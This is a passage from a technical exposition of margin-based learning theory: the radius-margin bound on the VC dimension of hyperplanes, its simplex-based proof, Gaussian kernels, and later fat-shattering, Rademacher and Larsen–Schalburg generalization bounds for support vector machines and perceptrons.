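This works only for even k, because an odd number of points can't be split into two equal groups. For odd k, Hush and Scovel give the points in the smaller group slightly more weight so that the bias cancels again. The resulting limit is slightly different.

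### The regular simplex

Vapnik's own approach was to find the best arrangement of k points, compute its margin, and work out from this how many points a given margin allows. He assumed, as symmetry suggests, that the best arrangement was the regular simplex, whose corners are all equally far apart. It is an equilateral triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four, and the corresponding shape in k − 1 dimensions for k points. Burges relied on the same assumption in his 1998 version of the proof and noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved it rigorously. Hush and Scovel proved it in 2001 by treating the problem as a game.

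Let R = 1. A placer puts k points inside the unit sphere, and an opponent then splits them into two groups. Let ρ be the width of the widest strip that separates the groups, which equals the shortest distance between their convex hulls. The placer tries to maximize ρ and the opponent tries to minimize it. Hyperplanes can shatter the points with margin Δ exactly when ρ ≥ 2Δ for every split.

1. Give the opponent more freedom without changing the outcome. The opponent now names a split and also one point in each of the two hulls, and the payoff is the squared distance between those two points. The best choice is the closest pair, so the outcome stays the same. The opponent may also choose the split at random, with the average as the payoff. This doesn't help either, since an average is never below its smallest term.

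2. Guess a good strategy for each player. The placer uses a regular simplex with its corners on the sphere. The opponent picks at random among the splits that are as even as possible, and names the average point of each group.

3. Check that the opponent can't do better against the simplex. If the two groups have a and k − a corners, the closest points of the hulls turn out to be the group averages, and their squared distance is k²/((k−1)a(k−a)). This is smallest when a is as close as possible to k/2, so the opponent's strategy is already the best.

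4. Check that the placer can't do better against this opponent. Put the origin at the average of the points. The expected squared distance between the two group averages is then a fixed positive number times the sum of the squared lengths of the points. That sum is at most k, by the argument about mean squared distances above, and the simplex reaches k.

Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which mathematicians call a saddle point, and a theorem of von Neumann then gives the value of the game. Step 4 limits the width for every arrangement, and step 3 shows that the simplex attains that limit. Putting the most even split into the formula from step 3 gives the width:

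- for even k, ρ = 2/√(k−1)
- for odd k, ρ = 2k/((k−1)√(k+1))

| Points k | Best arrangement | Width ρ of the narrowest strip (R = 1) | Ratio R²/Δ² = 4/ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ends of a diameter | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | equilateral triangle | 1.5 | 1.78 |
| 4 | tetrahedron | 1.15 | 3 |
| 5 | simplex in 4 dimensions | 1.02 | 3.84 |
| 6 | simplex in 5 dimensions | 0.89 | 5 |
| 7 | simplex in 6 dimensions | 0.82 | 5.88 |
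| 101 | simplex in 100 dimensions | 0.20 | 99.99 |

The tetrahedron shows why even splits are the hardest. Separating one corner from the other three leaves a strip 1.33 wide, while separating two corners from the other two leaves one only 1.15 wide. Burges had computed the same widths for the simplex by solving the support vector machine problem exactly, but his calculation can't rule out another arrangement of points whose narrowest strip is wider.

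The "+ 1" in Vapnik's bound comes from the bias, which allows one more point than hyperplanes through the origin do. An example is an even number k of points, each one unit along its own axis, which form the corners of a regular simplex. Their radius about the origin is 1 and the hardest labelling has margin 1/√k, so the ratio of squared radius to squared margin is k. But their distance from their own centre is only √((k−1)/k), as Mount works out in a simplified version of the proof. With a bias, the sphere can be centred anywhere, so the smaller radius counts and the ratio falls to k − 1.

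Hush and Scovel suspected that the regular simplex is the only arrangement that reaches the limit, but did not prove it. They also remarked that the relationship between their two proofs, the game and the average over balanced labellings, was unclear.

### Rounding up or down

Many statements of the theorem round R²/Δ² down, which is wrong. Burges noticed the error in the formula in Vapnik's 1995 book, took it to be a typo, and corrected it. The smallest counterexample is an equilateral triangle in the unit circle. A line that separates one corner from the other two can leave a strip 1.5 wide, the height of the triangle, so lines can shatter the three points with ρ = 1.5. Here R²/Δ² = 4/ρ² ≈ 1.78. Rounding down gives h ≤ 1 + 1 = 2, which is false, and rounding up gives h ≤ 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct.

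The error can arise only for odd k. A simplex with an odd number of corners needs a ratio of

(k − 1) − (k − 1)/k²

which is just below a whole number. Rounding down therefore fails only if the ratio falls in a narrow gap below an even whole number. The gap is 0.22 wide below 2 and only 0.01 wide below 100.

Everywhere else, rounding down would be correct, and rounding up gives one point too many when the ratio isn't a whole number. For example, when the ratio is 5.5 and the space has enough dimensions, hyperplanes can shatter six points but not seven, and the bound is seven. In the plane with R = 1, lines with a strip up to 1.5 wide can shatter three points. If the strip is between 1.5 and 2 wide, they can shatter only two, although the bound is still three, and if it is wider than 2, they can shatter only one. A difference of one point hardly matters when h is around 100, so for practical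 purposes the bound equals the VC dimension.

### Why the number of dimensions drops out

If the margin is a tenth of the radius, h is at most 101, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a million. The best arrangement of 101 points is a regular simplex, which fits into 100 dimensions, so extra dimensions don't allow a larger margin. The margin lowers h only if it exceeds roughly R/√d, which is about 3% of the radius for a thousand dimensions and 0.1% for a million.

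Both proofs rely on the fact that signed sums of many vectors can be made short through cancellation. This holds for Euclidean length but not for every measure of length. If we instead measure a vector's length by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates, the d points one unit along each axis have length 1. For every labelling of these points, the hyperplane through the origin whose weights are the labels is at distance 1 from all of them. The ratio of radius to margin is therefore 1, yet the hyperplanes shatter d points, so this measure of length gives no dimension-free bound in terms of the ratio.

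Ivanov and colleagues describe the intermediate cases. If the length of a random signed sum of k unit vectors grows no faster than k^(1/q) for some q between 1 and 2, the VC dimension is at most of the order of (R/Δ)^(q/(q−1)). Euclidean length has q = 2, which gives the familiar exponent of 2. With q = 1.5 the exponent is 3, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. Gurvits proved the bound and its converse, that learning at every margin is possible only if the growth condition holds for some q above 1. Ivanov and colleagues consider the theory for hyperplanes essentially complete.

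Their new results cover classifiers that test whether a point lies within a certain distance of a centre, with an unlabelled gap around that distance. They map the points into a feature space where this test becomes linear, apply the balanced-sign argument there, and again get a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension.

When the gap is wide enough, the proof doesn't need this machinery. Ashlagi and colleagues consider classifiers that label a point +1 if it lies within r of a centre and −1 if it lies beyond 3r. These classifiers can't shatter two points under any metric. To label both points +1, some centre must be within r of both, so the points are at most 2r apart. To label them differently, some centre must be within r of one and beyond 3r from the other, so the points are more than 2r apart, which contradicts the first bound.

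### Gaussian kernels

The bound is most useful when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. The Gaussian kernel, one of the most common choices for support vector machines, defines the dot product between the feature vectors of two inputs x and z as

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)

where the user chooses the width σ. The value is 1 if the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The corresponding feature space is infinite-dimensional.

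Burges proves that hyperplanes in this space have infinite VC dimension. For any number of inputs that are very far apart compared with σ, the dot product between any two of their feature vectors is close to 0, while that of each vector with itself is 1. The feature vectors are therefore almost at right angles and linearly independent, so hyperplanes can give them any labels. The ordinary VC bound thus gives no information about how such a classifier will do on new data. Yet support vector machines with this kernel often work very well, which Burges called a "striking conundrum".

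The margin still gives a finite bound. The squared length of a feature vector is K(x, x) = exp(0) = 1, so every input maps to a point on the unit sphere and R is at most 1. Since d is infinite, the theorem reduces to h ≤ ⌈R²/Δ²⌉ + 1, and hyperplanes with a margin of at least 0.1 can shatter at most 101 points. The proofs need no changes, because any k points span a finite-dimensional space and the argument takes place inside it.

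When the inputs are far apart, the classifier merely memorizes their labels, and Burges solves this case exactly. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative inputs, N in total, his solution gives ‖w‖² = 4N₊N₋/N. If the labels are balanced, this equals N, so the margin is 1/√N for every balanced labelling of the inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the margin is 0.01 and the ratio is 9,999, so by the theorem hyperplanes with that margin can shatter at most 10,000 points, which is the number of inputs.

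At the other extreme, suppose the inputs form two tight clusters, one for each label, that are far apart compared with σ. Inputs in the same cluster then have nearly the same feature vector, and the vectors for the two clusters are nearly orthogonal. These two vectors are about 1.41 apart, so Δ and R are both about 0.71 and the ratio is about 1, regardless of the number of inputs.

Most data fall between these cases, and the ratio also depends on σ. If σ is very small, even neighbouring inputs count as far apart, so any set of distinct inputs with balanced labels falls into the memorizing case, with a ratio close to N − 1.

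## Why the theorem does not by itself guarantee accuracy on new data

Hush and Scovel note that Vapnik's theorem did not immediately guarantee accuracy on new data, because it depends on the data. For example, if a support vector machine separates 10,000 training examples with a margin of a tenth of their radius, the theorem gives an h of at most 101. Putting this value into the error bound would seem to guarantee a true error of at most about 25% in any number of dimensions, but combining the two results this way requires a further argument. Mount looked for the full argument in the standard textbooks and found that most of them only cite it.

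### A class that depends on the sample

The error bound applies to a class of classifiers that we fix before seeing any data, and its proof counts the ways that class can label the ghost sample as well as the training examples.

The class of hyperplanes with margin at least Δ on the training sample depends on that sample, and ghost points can lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplane. Even for a fixed sample, the class has VC dimension at least d, whatever the value of Δ, provided one of its hyperplanes has a margin slightly above Δ. To see this, place d new points in general position on that hyperplane. Slight tilts and shifts of the hyperplane can give these points any labels while keeping the margin on the training examples at least Δ. This doesn't contradict the radius-margin bound, which counts only points outside the margin strip.

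We can't avoid the problem by requiring a margin on every possible point either, because any hyperplane that cuts through the ball containing the data passes through possible data points, so its margin on the whole ball is zero.

### Vapnik's complete sample

Vapnik's own proof, in his 1998 book (also called *Statistical Learning Theory*), includes the future points. As Mount describes it, the theorem concerns a "complete sample" made up of the training examples and a "working sample" of unlabelled points that the classifier must label later. The margin is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point in the complete sample.

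The argument works with this definition because no point of the complete sample lies inside the strip. Every hyperplane in the class therefore labels every point, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings. The class depends only on where the points are, not on their labels or on which of them are training examples. If the training examples are chosen at random from these points, the union bound works much as before.

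According to Mount, most applications seem to rely on a later theorem in the book, which leaves out the working sample. The book presents the later theorem as a consequence of the earlier one, but Mount found no proof that it follows. In practice, the learner never sees the future points, and Mount notes that most common support vector machine libraries don't accept unlabelled points.

Future points matter because they can narrow the margin. In the earlier four-point example, the vertical axis separates the points with a margin of 3. If the classifier later has to label a point at the origin, the axis runs through a point of the complete sample. The best alternative is to move the line 1.5 units to the left or right, which halves the margin and raises R²/Δ² from 2.8 to 11.1. One new point in the strip is enough to narrow the margin, so the theorem's margin tends to shrink as the classifier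 labels more points, and the margin on the training examples is only an upper limit on it.

Giving the learner the future points would cause other problems. In the example, two lines are equally good, so there is no longer a single best hyperplane. Mount also points out that the search stops being a convex optimization problem, the kind that software solves efficiently, because we don't know on which side of the hyperplane an unlabelled point should lie. We would also have to retrain the classifier for every new point. If we leave the future points out, the theorem may apply to a different hyperplane from the one the software returns. Mount still expects the training margin to give a guarantee, but through other proofs, such as those based on the fat-shattering dimension.

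### Burges's gap-tolerant classifiers

Burges instead used gap-tolerant classifiers, which give no label to points in the strip or outside the ball. These points count as correct. The size of the ball and the width of the strip are properties of the classifier, not of the sample, so we can fix nested classes in advance, one for each limit on the radius-margin ratio, and apply structural risk minimization. Training must only ensure that the classifier labels every training example, rightly or wrongly.

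Burges also has to redefine shattering, because the proof of the error bound counts the sets of points that the classifiers can get wrong, not the labellings they can produce. The two counts agree for ordinary classifiers but can differ if some points get no label. He therefore defines a class as shattering a set of points if, for every choice of true labels, some classifier in the class misclassifies every point. Points in the strip can't be wrong, so all the points must lie outside that classifier's strip, and the radius-margin bound applies.

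If points in the strip counted as errors, the margin would no longer lower the VC dimension h. When all the true labels are +1, counting these points as errors has the same effect as labelling them −1, which brings h back to at least d + 1.

Burges's guarantee covers only errors on new points that fall inside the ball and outside the strip. A trained support vector machine also labels the points in the strip, which are the closest to the boundary and often the hardest to get right. If the bound limits the counted errors to 5% and 30% of new points fall in the strip, the machine's true error could reach 35%. Burges acknowledges that his argument is not a rigorous proof for support vector machines, because they are not gap-tolerant classifiers, but he thinks it reasonable to conclude that they gain a similar kind of capacity control.

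The argument for gap-tolerant classifiers also has a problem that Burges does not discuss. Suppose d + 1 points in general position inside the ball all have true label +1. For any group of these points, some hyperplane separates the group from the rest. If the strip's negative edge lies on that hyperplane, the group falls beyond the strip on the negative side and the other points fall in the strip or on the positive side, so the classifier gets exactly this group wrong. Gap-tolerant classifiers can therefore produce every possible set of errors on d + 1 points, whatever their margin, and the proof depends on the number of such sets. Requiring a label for every training example doesn't help, because the ghost points can still fall in the strip. Mount found the same problem in Vapnik's argument.

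### Margin as an assumption about the source

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, treat the margin as a property of the data source. They study classes of partial concepts, which are classifiers that can leave some inputs unlabeled, marked ⋆. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) credits Long (2001) with introducing this kind of learning.

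A source fits a partial concept class if, with probability 1, for every finite sample from it, some concept in the class is defined on all the sampled points and matches their labels. The learner gets training examples from such a source and must label new points from it. An answer of ⋆ always counts as an error.

For hyperplanes with a margin, the class contains every partial concept whose labelled points fit in a ball of radius R, with the convex hulls of the positive and negative points at least 2Δ apart. We choose R and Δ before seeing any data, which fixes the class. Each concept is undefined in the strip between the two hulls because we assume that no data fall there, so the learner's classifier can assign labels everywhere.

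The radius-margin bound now limits a true VC dimension, because the proofs in the previous section used the same notion of shattering, so h is at most ⌈R²/Δ²⌉ + 1. Alon and colleagues show that h is also at least on the order of R²/Δ² if the space has enough dimensions.

The upper bound comes from the perceptron, a learning algorithm that takes the examples one at a time. For hyperplanes through the origin, it starts with w = 0 and adds yx to w whenever it gets an example x with label y wrong. Let w* be the unit weight vector of a hyperplane that separates the data with margin Δ. Each mistake increases w·w* by at least Δ and ‖w‖² by at most R². After k mistakes, w·w* is at least kΔ and ‖w‖ is at most R√k, so k ≤ R²/Δ². If the class shatters k points, an opponent can force k mistakes by always revealing the label that the learner did not predict. The class therefore can't shatter more than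 R²/Δ² points.

Alon and colleagues prove that a partial concept class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A class is PAC learnable if, for any target error and failure probability, some fixed number of examples is enough for every data distribution that fits the class. Hyperplanes with a margin are therefore learnable even in infinitely many dimensions.

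### Why uniform convergence fails

For ordinary classes, this result follows from uniform convergence, and any method that minimizes the training error within the class will learn. Neither is always true for partial classes.

Alon and colleagues give a simple example. Take 1,000 points, and let each concept label half of them −1 and leave the rest undefined. No concept outputs +1, so the class can't shatter even one point, and its VC dimension is 0. Suppose the data come uniformly from the 500 points that one concept labels. A learner that always answers −1 is never wrong. But a learner that has to return a concept from the class after seeing 100 different points must guess the other 400 from the 900 it hasn't seen, and on average it gets about 178 of them right. The returned concept has zero training error, but it is undefined on about 222 of the 500 points. Undefined points count as errors,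 so its true error is about 44%.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma fails too. The set of all functions that map n points to −1 or ⋆ also has VC dimension 0, but it contains 2^n functions, whereas the lemma's bound would be one.

We could try replacing every ⋆ with a label to get an ordinary class, which Alon and colleagues call a disambiguation. In the example, filling in −1 leaves a single classifier, which is ideal. For hyperplanes with a margin, extending each label to the middle of the strip gives the ordinary hyperplane classifiers, with VC dimension d + 1.

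Alon and colleagues construct a partial class with VC dimension 1 for which every disambiguation, or way of filling in the undefined labels, has infinite VC dimension. They start with a graph and divide its edges into n pieces. Each piece has two groups of vertices, and its edges join every vertex in one group to every vertex in the other. The pieces are the data points and the vertices are the concepts. A concept labels a piece −1 or +1 depending on which group contains its vertex, or ⋆ if neither does. Any two vertices joined by an edge therefore disagree on the piece that contains that edge, and filling in the ⋆ labels doesn't change this. If we give each filled-in labelling its own colour, no two joined vertices share a colour. But some graphs need more colours than any fixed power of n, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the VC dimension of the filled-in classes can't stay bounded.

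As of April 2025, it was not known whether hyperplanes with a margin have the same problem. Alon and colleagues thought it plausible that no disambiguation has a VC dimension bounded in terms of R and Δ alone. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about a different measure, the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any learner. For every disambiguation, the Littlestone dimension grows with d, at least in proportion to √(log d).

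In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) examined another way to get an ordinary class, by mapping the points into a lower-dimensional space with the same map for every concept and every source, and then using ordinary hyperplanes there. For points whose coordinates are all ±1, they proved that at a fixed margin this space still needs at least on the order of √(d/log d) dimensions, even if the hyperplanes are allowed a fixed error rate below one half.

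### Learning without uniform convergence

Alon and colleagues prove learnability with a variant of an older algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which labels one new point at a time:

1. Put the new point together with the N training points, and list every labelling of these N + 1 points that the class can produce without a ⋆.
2. Draw an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point.
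3. Turn each edge into an arrow so that no labelling has more than h outgoing arrows. This is always possible if the VC dimension is h.
4. Find the labellings that agree with the training labels. There are at most two. If there are two, an arrow joins them, and the learner uses the one to which it points.

The learner makes a mistake only if an arrow leads away from the true labelling at the new point. The true labelling has at most h outgoing arrows, and each of the N + 1 points is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a mistake, averaged over training sets, is at most h/(N + 1). With h = 101 and N = 10,000, that is about 1%.

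This is in effect Vapnik's complete sample with a single future point. The margin assumption ensures that the true labelling is on the list. Alon and colleagues get a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average by combining the algorithm with sample compression, which reconstructs a classifier from a small part of the training data.

This learner is far less convenient than a support vector machine, because it reuses the whole training set for every new point. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) describes a learner that needs only a way to check whether any concept in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. The number of training examples it needs grows roughly as h³.

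In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the source has a margin. Alon and colleagues therefore list partial classes for many values of R and Δ before seeing any data, and divide the allowed failure probability η among them. Once the data arrive, the learner picks the class with the smallest error bound among those that fit the training examples. With probability at least 1 − η, the true error is then at most of the order of

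(R²/Δ²)(ln N)²/N + ln(1/η)/N

where R and Δ are the radius and margin of the training data. This bound holds even if new points fall in the strip, which answers Mount's objection. It is loose, though: with a ratio of 100 and N = 10,000, the first term is already about 0.85 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. It also applies to the special learner that Alon and colleagues constructed, and not to the hyperplane that a support vector machine returns.

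## Margin bounds that do guarantee accuracy

In the late 1990s, researchers proved the first margin bounds that apply to the hyperplane a support vector machine returns. A 2025 theorem gave the best possible form of these bounds up to a constant factor.

Most of these bounds treat hyperplanes through the origin with a weight vector w of length 1. A bias can be handled by adding a coordinate, which loosens the bounds by a constant factor. Unless stated otherwise, R is now the radius of a ball around the origin that contains every point the source can produce. Δ is now a target margin that some examples may miss. The margin loss is the fraction of training examples that miss it, either by lying on the wrong side of the hyperplane or by lying within Δ of it.

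### The fat-shattering dimension

The simple argument failed because the class of hyperplanes with a margin on the sample changes with the sample. A valid argument can instead use the class of all hyperplanes, which is fixed in advance, and measure its flexibility only at a limited precision. Hush and Scovel credit the first rigorous bounds of this kind to a 1998 paper by Bartlett and to *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998).

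A class of real-valued functions, such as the linear functions f(x) = w·x, fat-shatters a set of points at scale γ if we can fix a threshold r_i for each point x_i such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least r_i + γ at the points labelled +1 and at most r_i − γ at those labelled −1. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class fat-shatters at that scale.

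For hyperplanes through the origin, it is at most R²/γ². The proof is the random-walk argument from Vapnik's theorem with one extra step. Adding up the k inequalities y_i(w·x_i − r_i) ≥ γ gives

w·(y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k) ≥ kγ + (y₁r₁ + … + y_kr_k)

Flipping all the labels changes the sign of the last bracket but not the length of the signed sum. The bracket is therefore non-negative for one of the two labellings, so the signed sum has length at least kγ for both. The rest of the proof is unchanged. This step would fail with a bias, which, unlike the thresholds, can differ between labellings.

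To derive an error bound, we again introduce a ghost sample and replace each function with a representative whose outputs differ from the function's by at most Δ/2 on all 2N points. If a hyperplane puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary with margin at least Δ but misclassifies many ghost points, its representative has a margin of at least Δ/2 on every training example and at most Δ/2 on those ghost points. The two samples therefore still differ under the representative. A union bound over the representatives completes the proof, whether or not ghost points fall inside the strip.

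A generalization of the Sauer–Shelah lemma by Alon and others limits the number of representatives. As Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, write it, the logarithm of that number is roughly the fat-shattering dimension at scale Δ/16 times two factors that each grow like ln N. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor's version for support vector machines, from 1999, therefore has a squared logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperplane with zero margin loss has a true error of at most the order of

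(R²/Δ²)(ln N)²/N + ln(1/δ)/N

If some examples miss the margin, the true error is at most the margin loss plus the square root of a term of this order.

The constants made these bounds useless in practice. Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers*, quote a version in which R²/Δ² is multiplied by 64. For R/Δ = 10 and N = 60,000, its upper bound on the true error is 3,400%. Even when the margin equals the radius, the largest margin possible, guaranteeing an error of at most 29% takes 153,892 examples.

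### The Rademacher bound, step by step

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, used a different measure of flexibility that removes the logarithms and gives small constants. Toss a fair coin for each training example to get random signs σ₁, …, σ_N. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is the average, over the coin tosses, of

the largest value over f in the class of (1/N)(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_Nf(x_N))

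Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise on a sample. A single function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. A class of ±1 classifiers that shatters the sample has complexity 1.

For a hyperplane f(x) = w·x with w of length 1, the sum equals w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σ_Nx_N). It is largest when w points in the same direction as the vector in parentheses, and it then equals that vector's length. By the earlier random-walk argument, this length is at most R√N on average. Dividing by N shows that the complexity is at most R/√N, in any number of dimensions.

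**From noise to new data.** Let G be a class of functions with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every g in G satisfies

average of g on new data ≤ average of g on the training data + 2 × complexity of G + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

The proof bounds the largest gap in the class between the average on new data and the average on the training sample. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most 1/N, so it is rarely far from its expected value, and the square-root term accounts for that deviation. To bound the expected value, we replace the new data with a ghost sample, a second independent sample of the same size. Swapping a training example with its ghost counterpart leaves the expected gap unchanged, so we can multiply each difference between counterparts by a random sign. Each of the two samples then contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor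 2.

The error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the hyperplane, however small the change in output, so a Rademacher complexity bound isn't useful when applied to it directly. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. It is 1 for an example on the wrong side, falls linearly to 0 at distance Δ on the correct side, and stays 0 beyond that. It is never below the error count and never above the margin loss. Its slope is at most 1/Δ in magnitude, so by Talagrand's lemma, passing a class of functions through it multiplies the class's Rademacher complexity by at most 1/Δ. The labels don't change the complexity, since a random sign times a label of ±1 is still a random sign.

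Put together, for a margin Δ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ every hyperplane satisfies

true error ≤ margin loss + 2R/(Δ√N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

For R/Δ = 10, N = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.082 and 0.005, so the true error is at most 8.7 percentage points above the margin loss. The unjustified shortcut of putting h = 101 into the VC bound gives 11.7 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the valid bound gives 21% and the shortcut gives 25%, so the shortcut's results are roughly right even though the shortcut is unjustified.

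The bound also gives sensible results at both extremes of the Gaussian kernel. When a support vector machine merely memorizes N balanced inputs that are far apart, the margin is 1/√N and the middle term is 2, so the bound is vacuous. For two tight clusters, with R = 1 and Δ of about 0.71, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 1.7% at N = 60,000.

Allowing some margin loss can make the bound much smaller. Suppose 2% of the 60,000 examples lie R/100 from the boundary and the rest lie at least R/10 away. Requiring zero margin loss gives a bound of about 82%. Allowing a 2% margin loss and using a margin of R/10 gives 10.7%.

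But we usually want to choose Δ after seeing the data. To allow this, *Margin Theory* proves the bound for a whole series of margins at once, each half the previous one, and gives the k-th margin a share δ/(2k²) of the failure probability. We then use the largest margin in the series that does not exceed the observed one. In the example, this rounds R/Δ up from 10 to 16 and raises the error bound from 8.7% to about 13.8%. A finer series, with each margin about 9% narrower than the one before, gives 9.8%. The same method produces margin bounds for deep networks, but the complexity calculations are harder.

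### How fast the guarantee can shrink

The Rademacher bound falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. The 1999 bound for zero margin loss falls almost as 1/N, which is much faster for large N, but it includes the squared logarithm. Several papers tried to combine the advantages of both. *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, from 2002, removed a factor of (ln N)² from the older bounds and cut a constant of about 1,000 to 9 or 18. McAllester gave a bound in 2003 that moves smoothly between the two cases, but it kept a 1/√N term even when every example met the margin.

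Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, removed that leftover term. Write t for R²/(Δ²N), the radius-margin ratio per training example, and q for the margin loss. Without constants and the terms in δ, the bounds compare as follows:

| | Added to the true error if q = 0 | Added to q otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor (1999) | t (ln N)² | √t · ln N |
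| Bartlett and Mendelson | √t | √t |
| McAllester (2003) | t ln N + √(ln N/N) | √(q t ln N) + t ln N + √(ln N/N) |
| Grønlund and colleagues | t ln N | √(q t ln N) + t ln N |
| Larsen and Schalburg (2025) | t ln(e/t) | √(q t ln(e/q)) + t ln(e/t) |

Grønlund and colleagues also proved that the logarithm remaining at q = 0 is necessary. In a numerical example of their construction, there are 11,500 possible data points, all equally likely and all labelled +1. Each has two non-zero coordinates, both R/√2, one that all points share and one of its own. After 60,000 random draws, about 60 of the points have typically never come up. A small positive weight in w on the shared coordinate gives every training example a margin of R/10. The rest of w's length allows slightly larger negative weights on the individual coordinates of 48 unseen points. The hyperplane misclassifies those 48 points, so its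 true error is about 0.4%. This exceeds the plain ratio t, which is only 0.17%, because of the logarithm that comes from the chance of leaving points unseen.

A support vector machine would instead return the hyperplane with the widest margin, which has a positive weight on the shared coordinate and no negative weights, so it classifies every point correctly. The example limits only what we can prove about all hyperplanes with a given margin at once.

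### The Larsen–Schalburg theorem

For a margin loss between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds of Grønlund and colleagues still differed by a factor of √(ln N / ln(1/q)). Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the gap. Their theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for any source on the ball of radius R, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperplane through the origin and every margin Δ between R/√N and R satisfy

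true error ≤ q + c [ √( q (t ln(e/q) + ln(e/δ)/N) ) + t ln(e/t) + ln(e/δ)/N ]

No bound that holds for every source and depends only on these quantities can improve on the theorem by more than a constant factor. If q is 2% in the running example, the factor under the root falls from ln N = 11.0 to ln(e/q) = 4.9, which shrinks that term by about a third. If q is about 30%, the theorem's bound is of the same order as the Rademacher bound. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so the Rademacher bound is still more convenient for calculating an actual number.

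The proof follows the plan of Grønlund and colleagues, which turns infinitely many hyperplanes into a finite list:

1. Multiply the data points and w by a random matrix that maps them into k dimensions. If k is a large enough multiple of R²/Δ², most dot products change by much less than Δ.
2. Round the projected w to a grid with spacing of about 1/√k, choosing at random whether to round each coordinate up or down so that the result is right on average. Only about e^(ck) grid points have a suitable length, for some constant c.
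3. Apply the union bound to the grid, using the margin Δ/2. The logarithm of the list's length is proportional to k, so k plays the role that h played in the VC bound.
4. Account for the points that the rounding moves across the Δ/2 line.

The extra logarithm in the bound of Grønlund and colleagues comes from step 4. They bounded the error from rounding separately on the source and on the training sample, and making both errors negligible requires k of about (R²/Δ²) ln N. Larsen and Schalburg observed that the two errors are almost equal, so they mostly cancel in the difference. The chance that a point crosses the line depends only on its original margin, because the random matrix has no preferred direction. This chance changes gradually with the margin, so the Rademacher argument can bound the difference, and k of about (R²/Δ²) ln(e/q) is enough. Larsen and Schalburg also need an infinite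 series of ever larger grids to handle the rare cases in which the rounded vector is too long.

Later work addresses related questions. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) covers classifiers that take a weighted vote of simpler ones, as in boosting. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) studies the exact guarantee in terms of the dimension d when there is no margin.

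### Bounds for the perceptron and the support vector machine

We can get better guarantees by analyzing the hyperplane that a particular algorithm returns. The simplest case is the perceptron, which Novikoff proved in the early 1960s makes at most R²/Δ² mistakes.

Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, in *From Margin To Sparsity* (2000), turned it into an error bound. The perceptron's final w is a sum of the examples on which it made mistakes, so it depends on a number k of examples that is at most R²/Δ². The other N − k examples then serve as a test set. The chance that a classifier built from k given examples has a true error above ε, yet gets the N − k others right, is at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). A union bound over all choices of the k examples, and over k itself, gives

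true error ≤ [ln C(N,k) + ln N + ln(1/δ)] / (N − k)

If R/Δ is 10, then k is at most 100, and for N = 60,000 the bound is about 1.3%, with no unspecified constants. The bound requires only that some hyperplane with a wide margin exists. The perceptron's own margin may be tiny, so the margin in the bound describes the data more than the chosen classifier.

Graepel and colleagues applied the bound to published results on 60,000 handwritten digits, with one classifier per digit and a polynomial kernel of degree 4. The perceptrons used between 643 and 1,920 examples. The guaranteed upper bounds on their error ranged from 6.0% to 14.6%, while their measured errors ranged from 0.2% to 0.7%. The support vector machines had nearly the same measured errors but used more examples on every digit, and their guarantees were worse, at 8.6% to 19.6%. The guarantees are far from vacuous, but they are around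 20 to 30 times the measured error for the perceptrons and 25 to 86 times for the support vector machines.

Graepel and colleagues took a radius-margin ratio of about 600 from Vapnik's book. At that ratio, the 1998 fat-shattering bound requires more than 410 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 11.2%, while the Rademacher bound requires about 200,000.

Herbrich and colleagues combined the two ideas. They let a learner build its hyperplane from 25 of 100 training points in 50 dimensions, tested it on the other 75, and counted the possible labellings with Vapnik's radius-margin bound. On their easiest artificial data, this guaranteed an error of at most 29%, while the measured error was zero. Like Burges's argument, the guarantee covers only new points that fall outside the strip.

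The oldest results for support vector machines bound the error averaged over training sets. *Margin Theory* shows that the average true error after training on N examples equals the average leave-one-out error on N + 1 examples. To compute the leave-one-out error, we remove each example in turn, retrain, and test on the removed example. The hyperplane changes only if the removed example is a support vector, one of the examples that determine the hyperplane. The average error is therefore at most the average fraction of examples that are support vectors. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) proves a leave-one-out bound for the widest-margin hyperplane on every separable data set, without assuming anything about where the data came from.

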